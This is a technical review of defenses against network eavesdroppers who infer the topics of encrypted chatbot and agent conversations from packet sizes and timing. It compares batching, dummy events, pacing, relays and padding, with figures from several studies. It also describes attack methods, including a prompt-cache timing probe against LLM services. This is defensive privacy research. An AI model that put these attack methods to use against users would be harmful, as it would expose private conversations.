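McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching by editing captured traffic. They merged records that arrived at the same moment, then replaced every *N* records with a single one, adding up the sizes and delays. This hides the length of each individual token from the classifier. For example, five records of 95, 93, 97, 92 and 96 bytes, arriving 20 milliseconds apart, become one record of 473 bytes after a gap of 100 milliseconds.

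For most of the highly exposed models McDonald and Bar Or tried, batches of five or more removed most of the risk. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose AUPRC fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. They don't know why, but one possible reason is that batching preserves an answer's total length and duration. Those totals may have been unusually informative for GPT-4o-mini, since timing alone had revealed more about it than about most of the other highly exposed models. In the survey, batches of nearly that size had not protected Qwen2.5 Plus either.

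Wei and colleagues tested batching against their attack on speculative decoding. Their server collected everything the model produced over 3 to 20 steps and sent it together. The table gives the lowest accuracy they report at 20 steps.

| Attack | LADE | REST | BiLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions known, no batching | 65% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Exact questions known, 20 steps | 9.2% | 52% | 11.2% |
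| Questions rephrased, no batching | 14% | 40% | 20% |
| Questions rephrased, 20 steps | 5.2% | 17.6% | 4% |

Random guessing among the 50 questions would score 2%, so even very large batches left a clear signal, especially for REST. One reason is that the number of tokens produced in 20 steps varies. A predictable passage might produce 45 tokens and a difficult one 25, so batch size still reflects how predictable the text is.

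A server could instead wait for a fixed number of tokens before sending each event. Predictable passages would fill a batch sooner, however, and the difference would show up in the timing. Batching by token count therefore works best with padding to hide the remaining differences in length, and pacing to hide how quickly each batch fills.

### How long the text waits

If a model produces *r* tokens per second and the server sends them in batches of *k*, the first token in each batch waits for

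(k − 1) / r seconds

The last token does not wait, so the average wait is half as long and the full answer finishes on time.

| Tokens per batch | First token's wait at 50 tokens per second | First token's wait at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 s | 0.4 s |
| 20 | 0.38 s | 1.9 s |
| 55 | 1.08 s | 5.4 s |

The last row uses the average batch size that McDonald and Bar Or estimated for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

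*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research on how people experience delay. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second preserves the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. By these thresholds, few people would notice the delay from batches of five with a fast model. With a slow model they would notice it, but it would probably not interrupt their thinking.

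A server can also avoid most of the initial wait by sending the first token alone and batching the rest. This reveals nothing about the text if the server does it for every answer and pads the first event to the same size as the others.

Batching also makes text appear in clumps. The most detailed evidence on text that arrives unevenly comes from *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025). More than 70 people rated short answers that appeared at 100, 20 or 10 tokens per second. Each answer also paused once, for three, five or seven seconds, either at the start or after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the text.

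The answer's accuracy affected the 15,174 usable ratings most, followed by its speed. The slowest speed lowered ratings sharply. Most people tolerated a three-second pause, but longer pauses clearly reduced satisfaction. Pauses near the beginning or end reduced it slightly more than those in the middle.

These pauses were much longer than batching would normally cause. The English answers were 300 to 400 characters long, or about 80 tokens, so at the fastest speed a three-second pause lasted several times as long as the text took to appear. Guo and colleagues included a pause in every setting they tested, so they had no uninterrupted stream for comparison. Their results suggest that people tolerate an occasional interruption, but don't show how people feel about text that advances in small jumps five times a second.

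The user's device can hide those jumps with a smoothing function like the one in Vercel's AI SDK. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the server sends ten at a time, a batch arrives every 200 milliseconds, and the browser can show one token every 20 milliseconds. The user sees steady text that starts 180 milliseconds late, while the eavesdropper sees only the batches. If the network delays a batch, the text will pause unless the browser has kept a few tokens in reserve, which would add a little more delay.

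### Dummy events

To avoid any delay, a server can add dummy events instead. McDonald and Bar Or prefer this to sending at a constant rate, because real tokens still leave as soon as they are ready. They simulated it by inserting dummies into recorded traffic at random intervals, about two for every real record, with sizes drawn from a bell curve fitted to the real sizes. This typically made the traffic two to three times as large.

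The table shows the attack's AUPRC when it used only record sizes or only timing.

| Model | Sizes, no dummies | Sizes, with dummies | Timing, no dummies | Timing, with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 90.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, from Azure | 87.8% | 70.8% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, from OpenAI | 95.1% | 84.3% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% | 88.6% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
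| GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI | 98.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, from Azure | 86.6% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.5% | 79.4% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.0% | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

Dummy events disguised sizes best for some of the services that sent about one token per event. They had little effect for Claude 3 Haiku and no measurable effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already sent tokens in batches. A classifier may identify those models' answers mainly by their overall length and duration, and dummy events scattered through an answer do not change its duration.

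Only five of the eight models fit McDonald and Bar Or's statement that timing attacks lost 3 to 8 percentage points. The figures without dummies already include some protection, because the simulation first merged records that arrived within five milliseconds of each other. Size-based attacks on DeepSeek R1 on Azure scored at least 95.5% in the main survey but 87.8% in the simulation, and merging may explain much of that difference.

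When the attack on GPT-4o-mini used both signals, dummy events reduced its AUPRC from 98.1% to 93.3%, slightly more than batches of five did. Dummy events can triple the traffic, whereas batching reduces it but delays some of the text.

Zhang and colleagues simulated dummies by inserting copies of packets at random positions, then measured their topic classifier's accuracy again. The percentages at the top of the table are the number of dummies as a share of the real packets.

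| Test | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, legal | 94.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek, medical | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| Chatbot built on GPT, legal | 90.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| Chatbot built on GPT, medical | 90.5% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% |
| Simulated chatbot, legal | 87.0% | 90.9% | 77.1% | 17.2% | 13.0% |
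| Simulated chatbot, medical | 68.8% | 94.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 31.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report that adding up to 20% dummy events lowered accuracy by an average of 2 points. That figure appears to average all the rates they tested up to 20%. At 20%, accuracy averaged 81% across the six tests, about ten points below the average without a defense. Almost all of that drop came from the medical test on the simulated chatbot. Accuracy in the other five tests changed little on average, although it fell noticeably on the simulated chatbot's legal questions.

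With more dummies, accuracy collapsed in most of the tests. This seems to conflict with the results of McDonald and Bar Or, who added even more dummies but saw only a modest effect. The figures are not directly comparable, because these tests measured accuracy over ten topics, while McDonald and Bar Or measured AUPRC for a single topic. The difference may also depend on whether each team retrained its classifier on traffic that contained dummies.

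Retraining matters because a classifier trained on undefended traffic can lose much of its accuracy on defended traffic even if most of the information is still there. If dummies add 50% more packets, the 100th real packet arrives as roughly the 150th in the sequence, so the patterns the classifier learned would appear in different positions. A real eavesdropper could avoid this problem by training on recordings of the defended service.

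Neither team says explicitly whether it retrained. McDonald and Bar Or's set-up implies that they altered the recordings before training, which would make theirs the fairer test. In Zhang and colleagues' table, accuracy on the simulated chatbot's medical questions rose from 69% with 1% dummies to 94% with 5%. A classifier trained only once should not improve that much as the noise increases, so the researchers may have trained a new one for each rate, and some of the training runs may have gone badly. If so, some of the collapses in accuracy at 50% and 100% dummies could also be failed runs, which an eavesdropper would repeat with different settings. These results are therefore weak evidence that a large number of dummies would protect a live service.

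### Sending on a timetable

A pacing server sends events of a fixed size at a fixed interval, whatever the model is doing. Suppose it sends an event every 100 milliseconds, with room for 32 characters of text. A model writing 50 tokens per second produces about 22 characters in that time. If speculative decoding yields 45 characters at once, the next event carries 32 and the other 13 wait for the following event. If the model stalls, the server sends an event containing only padding.

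Pacing does not have to increase traffic. With DeepSeek's 264-byte overhead, each of these events would be 296 bytes long, so a ten-second answer would take 100 events, or about 30 kilobytes. Sending the same 500 tokens one at a time, with no defense, would take about 133 kilobytes because every token would carry its own overhead.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used timing alone to distinguish medical conversations from coding ones 82% of the time on GPT-4o. They proposed pacing as a defense, with the server sending one token at each tick of a clock. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. The empty messages must be the same size as the real ones, or an eavesdropper could pick them out.

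Carlini and Nasr used measured gaps between packets to estimate how much pacing would delay tokens and increase traffic. Sending a packet every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. They consider pacing practical for language models because the gaps between tokens fall within a fairly narrow range and few are very long.

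The two estimates are hard to reconcile if all messages are the same size. An increase of 50% to 300% at 100 messages per second implies that the model was producing between 25 and 67 real messages per second. A server sending one token every 80 milliseconds sends only 12.5 per second, so it would fall behind, and a 500-token answer that took 20 seconds to generate would take 40 seconds to send. To keep up, the server would have to put several tokens in each message, as in the 32-character example. The estimates still illustrate the basic trade-off that sending messages more often reduces delay but wastes more data.

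A server could avoid falling behind by adjusting its sending rate to the model's current speed, but those adjustments would restore some of the timing leak. Choosing one fixed rate for each model is safer. That rate has to be high enough to keep up with the model and fast enough for the user.

The evidence on what users want is mixed. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a study in which 100 people read a bedtime story and an explanation of an economic concept. The text started at 3 to 8 words per second, and readers could ask for it to speed up or slow down. The researchers calculated that streaming at people's preferred speeds would use 63% less computing power while keeping 99% of them satisfied. This suggests that many readers do not need text as fast as a model can write it.

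In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, however, ratings fell sharply at 10 tokens (roughly seven or eight words) per second. Their participants were judging dozens of short answers in a row, so they may have been less patient than someone reading a story. People who skim an answer or copy code from it would also want the text faster than they could read it. A timetable that matches reading speed would suit some uses of a chatbot and irritate people in others.

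Wei and colleagues suggest a looser form of pacing for speculative decoding. If the model produces three tokens in a 60-millisecond step, the server could send them 20 milliseconds apart instead of all at once. An eavesdropper could still count the packets in each step, so the server would have to limit the number of packets per step and carry extra tokens into the next one. Wei and colleagues did not test this, and expect the added delay to depend on the model and the decoding method.

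### What pacing still reveals

Carlini and Nasr say that a constant rate would stop their attacks completely, but in their tests on open models they requested only 150 tokens per answer so that length could not help the classifier. Ordinary answers vary in length, and a paced stream normally stops when the answer does. In the 100-millisecond example, an eavesdropper who counts 100 events knows that the answer took about ten seconds and can guess that it was around 500 tokens long.

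Even that can be sensitive. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie, who used total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer. From that number they could infer, for example, which language a model was translating into, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

A server could hide the exact duration of an answer by sending dummy events until the next multiple of five seconds. Answers that took 7.2 and 9.6 seconds would then both appear to take ten. The user would not have to wait, because the browser can read the encrypted marker that ends the answer and ignore everything after it. At ten events per second, the extra traffic would never exceed 50 events, or about 15 kilobytes. An eavesdropper would still learn which five-second range the duration fell into.

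The clock also has to start when the request arrives. If the server sends nothing until the model produces its first token, the delay can reveal something about the prompt.

### Why the whole stream has to shift

Delaying the first token to hide the initial wait can create a new clue. Yan and Zhang (2026) encountered this problem in *Mirage* while designing a defense against a different attack. Many services store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the first token arrives sooner. A malicious customer can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send each guess, and time the replies to see which one matches stored work. This attacker does not need to watch the victim's connection.

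One defense is to delay the first token when it is ready too soon, but the model keeps generating tokens during the delay. In one of Yan and Zhang's tests, the first token normally arrived after 150 milliseconds, and Mirage delayed it to 418 milliseconds when it detected an attack. At 50 tokens per second, the model would have 14 tokens ready by then, and a server that had held back only the first would release all 14 at once. The burst would reveal the delay, and its size would show roughly how long the delay was.

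Mirage therefore delays every event by the same amount. If *aᵢ* is the time when event *i* is ready and Δ is the delay, the event leaves at

eᵢ = aᵢ + Δ

In this example, Δ is 268 milliseconds. The tokens leave at 418, 438, 458 milliseconds and so on, still 20 milliseconds apart. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one attack's success rate fell from 92.4% to 0.2%.

Shifting the stream gives much less protection against someone watching the network. It preserves every gap between events, including the bursts caused by speculative decoding, and Yan and Zhang do not try to hide the number of tokens. Mirage can also limit its delays to suspicious activity, because the attacker it defends against has to send many guesses to the server. A network eavesdropper sends nothing, so the server cannot tell which conversations need protection and has to defend them all. A pacing server avoids the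 burst because the waiting tokens leave at the same fixed rate as the rest.

### Answers without streaming

The largest possible batch is the whole answer. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer would appear after 10 seconds instead of almost immediately, and a 2,000-token answer would appear after 40 seconds. A model that writes 200 tokens per second would finish the 500-token answer in 2.5 seconds.

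The eavesdropper would see one response and could measure only its total size and how long it took. Padding can disguise the size, but to disguise the time, the server would have to delay a finished answer, so the user would wait even longer.

Research suggests that people tolerate long waits better than the older thresholds imply. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o and made each person wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of every answer. The delay did not noticeably change how people used the chatbot. Those who waited only two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the model was thinking, although the longer waits frustrated some people or made them doubt the system's reliability.

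*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports contrary evidence. After talking with virtual agents that responded at three different speeds, 31 of 54 people preferred an agent with the shortest delay (1.5 seconds), and 33 disliked an agent with the longest (6.5 seconds). If speed had made no difference, about 18 would have chosen each.

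The experiments differ in two ways that could explain their conflicting results. People expect a quick reply in conversation, but may accept a pause when they have asked for help with writing. Participants in the virtual-agent study could also compare fast agents with slow ones, while each of Tan's participants experienced only one delay. The second difference matters commercially because users could compare a provider that turned off streaming with competitors that still streamed.

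Tan's participants also saw the answer stream at 25 tokens per second once it began, so they could start reading before it was complete. The experiment therefore shows that people will wait for an answer to start, but not that they would wait for the whole answer to arrive at once.

The extra wait would be less noticeable with models that reason before they answer. Tan and colleagues chose 20 seconds partly because such models can take that long to begin. If a model reasons for 20 seconds and then writes 500 tokens at 50 per second, a user who receives the whole answer at once starts reading after 30 seconds instead of 20.

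A setting that turns streaming off would protect people better if it applied to a whole account, or to every user of a service such as a medical chatbot. If people turned streaming off only for sensitive questions, an eavesdropper could see which answers arrived in one piece and single out those conversations.

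## Rewriting prompts and relaying traffic

An application can leave its stream unchanged and rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. In one experiment, rewriting made it harder to tell which model was answering, but the researchers did not test whether it hid the subject of the conversation. A user can also send traffic through a relay, a server that another company runs between the user and the provider. A relay can hide the user from someone watching near the provider, but someone on the user's own Wi-Fi can still see the size and timing of the stream unless the relay changes them.

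### Rewriting the prompt

Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt, a method taken from LLMmap, a tool that identifies models by the way they answer. They then tested a classifier trained on traffic from one fixed configuration to identify which of ten models was answering. The added instructions cut its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Random guessing would score 10%.

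These figures are about identifying the model, not the topic of the conversation. Knowing the model mainly helps an eavesdropper choose the right training data for a topic classifier. To identify categories of prompt, Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, but they did not repeat that test with wrapped prompts. A wrapped question about a rash still gets an answer about a rash, so an eavesdropper could probably still recognize the topic.

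The test also made the eavesdropper's task easier, because the models ran on the researchers' own server and the classifier had the full list of candidates in advance. But it favoured the defense in that the classifier had not been trained on wrapped prompts. If an application wraps every prompt in the same way, an eavesdropper can open an account, record the wrapped traffic and train on it, which would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

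Part of the fingerprint may come from the serving software rather than from how the models write. The size of the smallest burst of data in a response hardly varied for any one model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software may send different closing messages or metadata for each model. One candidate is the model's name, which some services repeat in every event. The ten names, as the paper lists them, have eight different lengths. The classifier most often confused Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning with LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, and both names are 20 characters long. The paper doesn't print the events, so this could be a coincidence. If it isn't, padding the wrapper would remove much of the fingerprint, but rewriting the prompt would not affect that part.

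Wrapping does little to hide the length of a question, because the same instructions add the same number of characters to every prompt. In this benchmark, the median request for a summary, which includes the text to summarize, was 1,388 bytes long, while the median mathematics question was 78 bytes. A classifier using only the requests identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

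Padding the requests would not be enough, however, because the classifier was right 67.4% of the time using only the answers. The abstract's figure of 76.7% does not appear in the detailed results.

### Changing the temperature

Pouryousef and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the models' wording is. The accuracy of model identification fell from 93.2% to 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, to 88.8% at 0.5 and to 80.0% at 1.5. Accuracy was lower at both ends than in the middle, so the classifier probably did worse the further the temperature was from the one it had trained on, and randomness by itself does not seem to protect the user.

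McDonald and Bar Or found that temperature had no significant effect on topic detection when they tested GPT-4o on Azure at 21 temperatures between 0 and 1, with five trials at each. At most, the attack worked slightly less well in the upper half of that range (p = 0.099).

The two results are compatible. Changing the temperature can confuse a classifier trained only at other temperatures, but an eavesdropper who trains one on traffic at the new temperature loses little accuracy. Settings well above 1 also tend to make a model's answers less coherent, so a provider can make only limited use of temperature as a defense.

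### Why agents need a different defense

An agent is a program that uses a model to plan a task and carry it out with tools, such as a web search or a code editor. Instead of one question and one streamed answer, it produces a series of requests. Suppose that a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug:

1. The agent sends the model a 4-kilobyte request, and the model asks to read a file.
2. The agent reads the file and sends a second request of 34 kilobytes, containing the conversation so far and the file.
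3. The model asks to run some tests. They take 12 seconds, and the agent sends the results in a third request of 36 kilobytes.

A padding field in the model's answers hides the length of the tokens in each event. An eavesdropper still sees three requests of 4, 34 and 36 kilobytes and a 12-second pause before the last. Batching and pacing the answers would not hide the request sizes or the pause either. Providers' padding may also not cover the whole answer. A developer reported in 2025 that OpenAI's padding field was missing from tool calls.

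Pouryousef and colleagues measured how much such a pattern reveals. They ran teams of two to five agents on ten types of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and medical reasoning. Half of the set-ups used a star, in which a central planner directed the team, and the other half used a graph, in which every agent could talk to every other. All the agents used the same small Llama model, so differences between models could not help the classifier. The researchers report 2,838 successful runs in the abstract, but in the description of the method they say they kept 3,970.

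| What the eavesdropper used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents' traffic with the model | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| The same traffic without any size information | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent's traffic | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

The abstract gives a best accuracy of 90.7%, which is higher than any figure in the detailed results. The second row matters most for defenders because it shows that even if padding hid the size of every message, an attacker could still use the messages' timing, number and direction to identify the task more than half of the time.

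The most useful measurement in both arrangements was the size of the larger bursts that agents sent *to* the model. Seven of the ten most useful measurements in the graph arrangement described this outgoing traffic, as did five of the ten in the star. The padding fields that providers have adopted cover only traffic from the model.

The experiment made eavesdropping easier than it would be in practice. The eavesdropper knew the ten possible tasks and when each run began and ended, and the researchers recorded the traffic inside their own server, without interference from a real network. A classifier trained on one arrangement of agents and tested on the other was only 52% accurate, compared with 83% when the arrangement stayed the same. An eavesdropper would therefore need to know roughly how the victim's agents work together.

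*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) accepts that batching and padding largely stop current attempts to reconstruct dialogue, but argues that research on chat traffic does not apply to agents. Its attack, AgentPrint, tries to identify which agent a person is using. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

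Who can see this traffic depends on where the agent runs. A coding agent on a laptop sends every request across the user's Wi-Fi. If the agent runs on the application's server, the user's connection carries only the instructions, the answer and any progress reports. Long pauses between those reports could still reveal when a tool was running.

### What each observer sees through a relay

Zhang and colleagues regard deployment as the main obstacle to stronger defenses. For the future, they propose a standard toolkit that combines several protections, including Oblivious HTTP, with Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a model. Both are relay systems that mainly address a different observer. The observer in Zhang's attack watches the user's connection.

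| Route | Someone on the user's Wi-Fi | The relay's operator | Someone near the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious HTTP, including Private Cloud Compute | Knows the user; sees sizes and timing | Knows the user; sees sizes and timing | Sees sizes and timing, but not who the user is |
| Ordinary VPN | Knows the user; sees sizes and timing, but not the service's address | Knows the user and the service; sees sizes and timing | Sees sizes and timing, but not who the user is |
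| VPN that reshapes traffic | Knows the user; sees disguised sizes and timing | Knows the user and the service; sees the original sizes and timing | Sees the original sizes and timing, but not who the user is |

### Oblivious HTTP

With Oblivious HTTP, the user's device encrypts a request so that only the provider's gateway can read it, and sends it to a relay run by a different company. The relay has the user's network address but cannot read the request, which it forwards from its own address so that the user's stays hidden from the gateway. According to the IETF's *RFC 9458*, which defines the system, this prevents anyone except the user from connecting the user with the text, as long as the two companies do not share what they know.

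The promise holds only if the request itself does not identify the user. A cookie or an account login would identify them immediately. A program that resends the whole conversation with each question also lets the provider link the requests, because each one contains the previous one.

Traffic analysis is outside the standard's scope. A network observer can still study the size and timing of messages, and may be able to match those entering the relay with those leaving it. Matching is harder when the relay is busy. The relay may also delay requests, but the IETF says it should do so only if users at least know about it. The standard also allows padding but does not require it.

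A relay adds a new observer, its operator, who can see more than a neighbour on the user's Wi-Fi. The user's TLS connection terminates at the relay, so the operator can see exactly where each encrypted message starts and stops, and whose message it is. A dishonest operator could use this information to run a topic classifier.

The original version of Oblivious HTTP would incidentally hide individual token lengths because it encrypts a response as a single unit. The user's device has to receive the whole response before decrypting any of it, which rules out streaming. *Chunked Oblivious HTTP Messages* (Pauly and Thomson, 2026) defines a version that encrypts a response in separate chunks, each preceded by its length. If the gateway puts one event in each chunk, the lengths of the chunks for " is" and " Portuguese" again differ by eight bytes.

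Chunks can carry most application-layer measures unchanged. The relay cannot read a provider's padding field, so it cannot strip it out as a downstream application might. A server would have to fill each dummy event with padding, because a receiver has to treat an empty chunk as an error unless it is the last one.

The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026), which approved the chunked version in February, records that the working group was concerned about timing attacks. If a user's device waits for part of a response before sending the rest of its request, the gateway can measure the round trip and learn something about the user's location. Pauly and Thomson advise against using the system for such exchanges. This concern is narrower than token timing, and it does not apply to a chatbot that sends its prompt in one piece and receives the answer in many.

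Deployment is less of an obstacle than Zhang and colleagues feared, at least for large companies. The IESG lists working systems at Cloudflare and Apple, and software from Microsoft and Google.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute runs AI tasks that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can access the data in a request, and that the servers keep nothing after they respond. It uses Oblivious HTTP to hide the user's IP address from these servers. Instead of using an account, the device proves that it is allowed to use the service by presenting tokens that Apple signed without seeing them, so Apple should not be able to tell later which device a token came from.

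*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), the first outside examination of the software on users' devices, found weaknesses in those tokens. Apple's servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times, and an extra value stored with each token could link several requests to the same device. Apple limits that risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request. These flaws concern what Apple's servers could learn about a user, and fixing them would not change what a neighbour sees.

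Dittmar and colleagues examined the tokens and the quality of the model's answers, but not the size and timing of the traffic, so how much the stream reveals is an open question. A request to summarize an email has to include the email, so without padding, an observer could tell roughly how long the email was from the size of the request.

Tasks that run on the device are safer because they send no request that an eavesdropper could measure. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's features on a Mac, proofreading and rewriting used the local model, while summaries and suggested email replies went to the cloud. The software chooses between them without notifying the user and has no setting to use only local models.

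### VPNs that reshape traffic

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts all of a device's traffic as far as the VPN company's server, which forwards it. An ordinary VPN hides the chatbot's address from a neighbour on the Wi-Fi, but it adds about the same number of bytes to every packet, so the neighbour can still see differences in packet length. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* notes that people who browse through VPNs or Tor, an anonymity network, may still reveal which websites they visit.

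Mullvad, a Swedish VPN company, offers an optional feature that tries to prevent this. According to Mullvad's *DAITA*, the feature keeps packet sizes constant, adds random background traffic and distorts the data's pattern. The company released it in May 2024, and a second version has since reached all its apps, according to TechRadar's *Mullvad VPN promises to be even better at protecting you*.

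Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) explain the technology behind it in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*. Small programs on both the user's device and the VPN server react to the traffic. When a packet leaves, for example, a program may schedule a dummy packet or briefly hold back outgoing traffic. The researchers generate these programs at random, keep those that stay within limits on delay and extra data, and give each connection a different one. An eavesdropper then cannot train on the exact defense the victim is using, but can still train on a large sample of similar defenses.

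For a streamed answer, the constant packet size should be the most useful part, because it makes a packet with one short token look the same as a packet with three long ones. If every packet were 1,400 bytes, a 500-token answer sent one token at a time would take up 700 kilobytes, not counting dummy packets. Timing is harder to disguise. In the researchers' default settings, a hold lasts at most 100 milliseconds, long enough for a model writing 50 tokens a second to produce five. Those five packets then leave together, and an eavesdropper can count them, along with any dummies among them.

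Pulls and colleagues tested their defenses in simulation against attacks that identify websites, videos and types of Tor connection. They did not test answers from language models, so how well the defenses protect chatbots has not been measured. Thousands of people used the technology every day during its first year, so it is at least practical.

Users can turn on such a VPN themselves, which is an advantage over any provider-side defense. It covers prompts as well as answers, the requests of an agent on the user's laptop, and downstream applications that have dropped their provider's padding. However, a long upload still needs more packets than a short one.

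The VPN server removes the dummy traffic and forwards the original stream, so someone between that server and the provider sees the stream's real sizes and timing, but not whose it is. A state that can watch both sides of the server might use timing to match the stream to a user. The VPN company already knows the user's address and handles the undisguised stream. Only measures inside the stream, such as a provider's padding field, hide token lengths from the company that runs the relay.

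## What theory and earlier web defenses say about the cost of hiding traffic

Experiments test specific attacks against specific defenses, while information theory can set limits on every attack, including those nobody has tried. For a chatbot, some of these limits can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. Researchers have studied how encrypted traffic reveals which web pages people visit for more than 20 years, and most of the low-overhead defenses they tested failed.

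### Measuring a leak in bits

Let *X* be what an eavesdropper wants to know, such as the topic of a conversation, and let *Y* be the traffic. The eavesdropper's uncertainty about *X* is its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of topic x. With ten equally likely topics, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The leak is the *mutual information* between the topic and the traffic:

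I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The leak is the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the topic before seeing the traffic, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With a leak of zero, the eavesdropper learns nothing about the topic from the traffic, and with a leak of 3.3 bits, the eavesdropper can always identify it.

If a defense leaves only *k* possible traffic patterns, it leaks at most log₂ *k* bits. Suppose a server sends equal-sized events at a steady pace and adds dummy events until the answer's length reaches a power of two. Answers of 1 to 4,096 tokens then fall into 13 classes (1, 2, 4, ..., 4,096), so at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, can leak. Without the padding, the exact length could leak up to 12 bits. Padding adds the most traffic to an answer of 2,049 tokens, which almost doubles to 4,096.

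The actual leak can be well below that ceiling. If every length were equally likely, half of all answers would fall into the largest class and a quarter into the next, and the class would reveal only 2 bits on average. But even when the average is low, the leak can be serious for a few people. If only one topic ever produced answers of more than 2,048 tokens, an observer could identify the topic of every such answer.

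A 3.7-bit limit on leakage guarantees no protection when there are only ten topics, because there are only 3.3 bits to learn. The limit is more useful when there are many possibilities. Seeing one of *k* patterns can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most *k*. If a user is asking about one of 10,000 equally likely documents, an eavesdropper who sees one of 13 patterns will guess the document correctly at most 0.13% of the time.

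### Cheaper rounding

*Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) proposed a finer scheme called Padmé. It rounds the length up so that its last few binary digits are zero, with more zeros for longer messages. Lengths from 1,024 to 2,047 round up to a multiple of 64, so an answer of 1,030 tokens becomes 1,088 instead of 2,048. Padmé adds at most about 11%, and the percentage shrinks as messages grow.

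The table compares several ways of rounding the lengths of answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The last row corresponds to rounding the duration up to the next multiple of five seconds, for a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

| Rounding | Classes | Largest possible leak | Most tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 12.0 bits | 0 |
| Padmé | 108 | 6.8 bits | 127 |
| Power of two | 13 | 3.7 bits | 2,047 |
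| Multiple of 250 | 17 | 4.1 bits | 249 |

For chatbot answers, rounding sizes up to multiples of 250 seems the best trade-off. Nikitin and colleagues rejected fixed steps because they wanted one rule for everything from short messages to films, and no single step suits both. Chatbot answers cover a much narrower range of sizes. Padmé is more useful for uploads, which can be a single line or a large file. In tests on 56,517 Ubuntu software packages, it cut the share that an observer could identify by size alone from 83% to 3%. Across all the collections in the study, it added an average of 3% to the data.

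Long runs of dummy events can also fail to hide an answer's length if the user replies before they finish. Rounding a 2,049-token answer up to the next power of two would keep the stream going for another 41 seconds. If the user sends the next question 15 seconds into the dummy events, the eavesdropper can tell that the real answer has already ended. A five-second tail leaves much less time for that to happen.

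### How leaks add up

Each further answer gives the eavesdropper another pattern. Two answers can produce 13 × 13 = 169 combinations, which raises the upper limit on the chance of guessing the document from 0.13% to 1.7%. Three answers raise it to 22%. Four can produce 28,561 combinations, more than the number of documents, so the limit no longer rules out guessing correctly every time. Measured in bits, the most the eavesdropper can learn grows by 3.7 with each answer, up to the amount needed to identify the document.

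Weak evidence can become strong in the same way. Suppose a classifier is right 62% of the time about which of two subjects a user is discussing. If its errors are independent, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time over 25 conversations on the same subject, and more than 99% of the time over 101. As with repeated false alarms, related errors would slow the improvement.

### When a leak is inevitable

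The size-class argument sets a ceiling on the leak. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, set a floor. Their theorem compares two subjects and has five conditions:

1. Encryption, padding and the network change the traffic by an average distance of at most *C*, counting changes in size, timing and direction.
2. Before those changes, some statistic of the traffic, such as its total size, differs between the two subjects by at least Δ on average.
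3. The statistic changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance.
4. The observer's measurements preserve at least a share ρ of any difference, where ρ is above zero.
5. *C* is smaller than Δ / 2L.

The changes can move each subject's average by at most LC, so together they can close the gap by at most 2LC. The fifth condition ensures that some of the gap remains. If the subjects are equally likely, then

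I(X; Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

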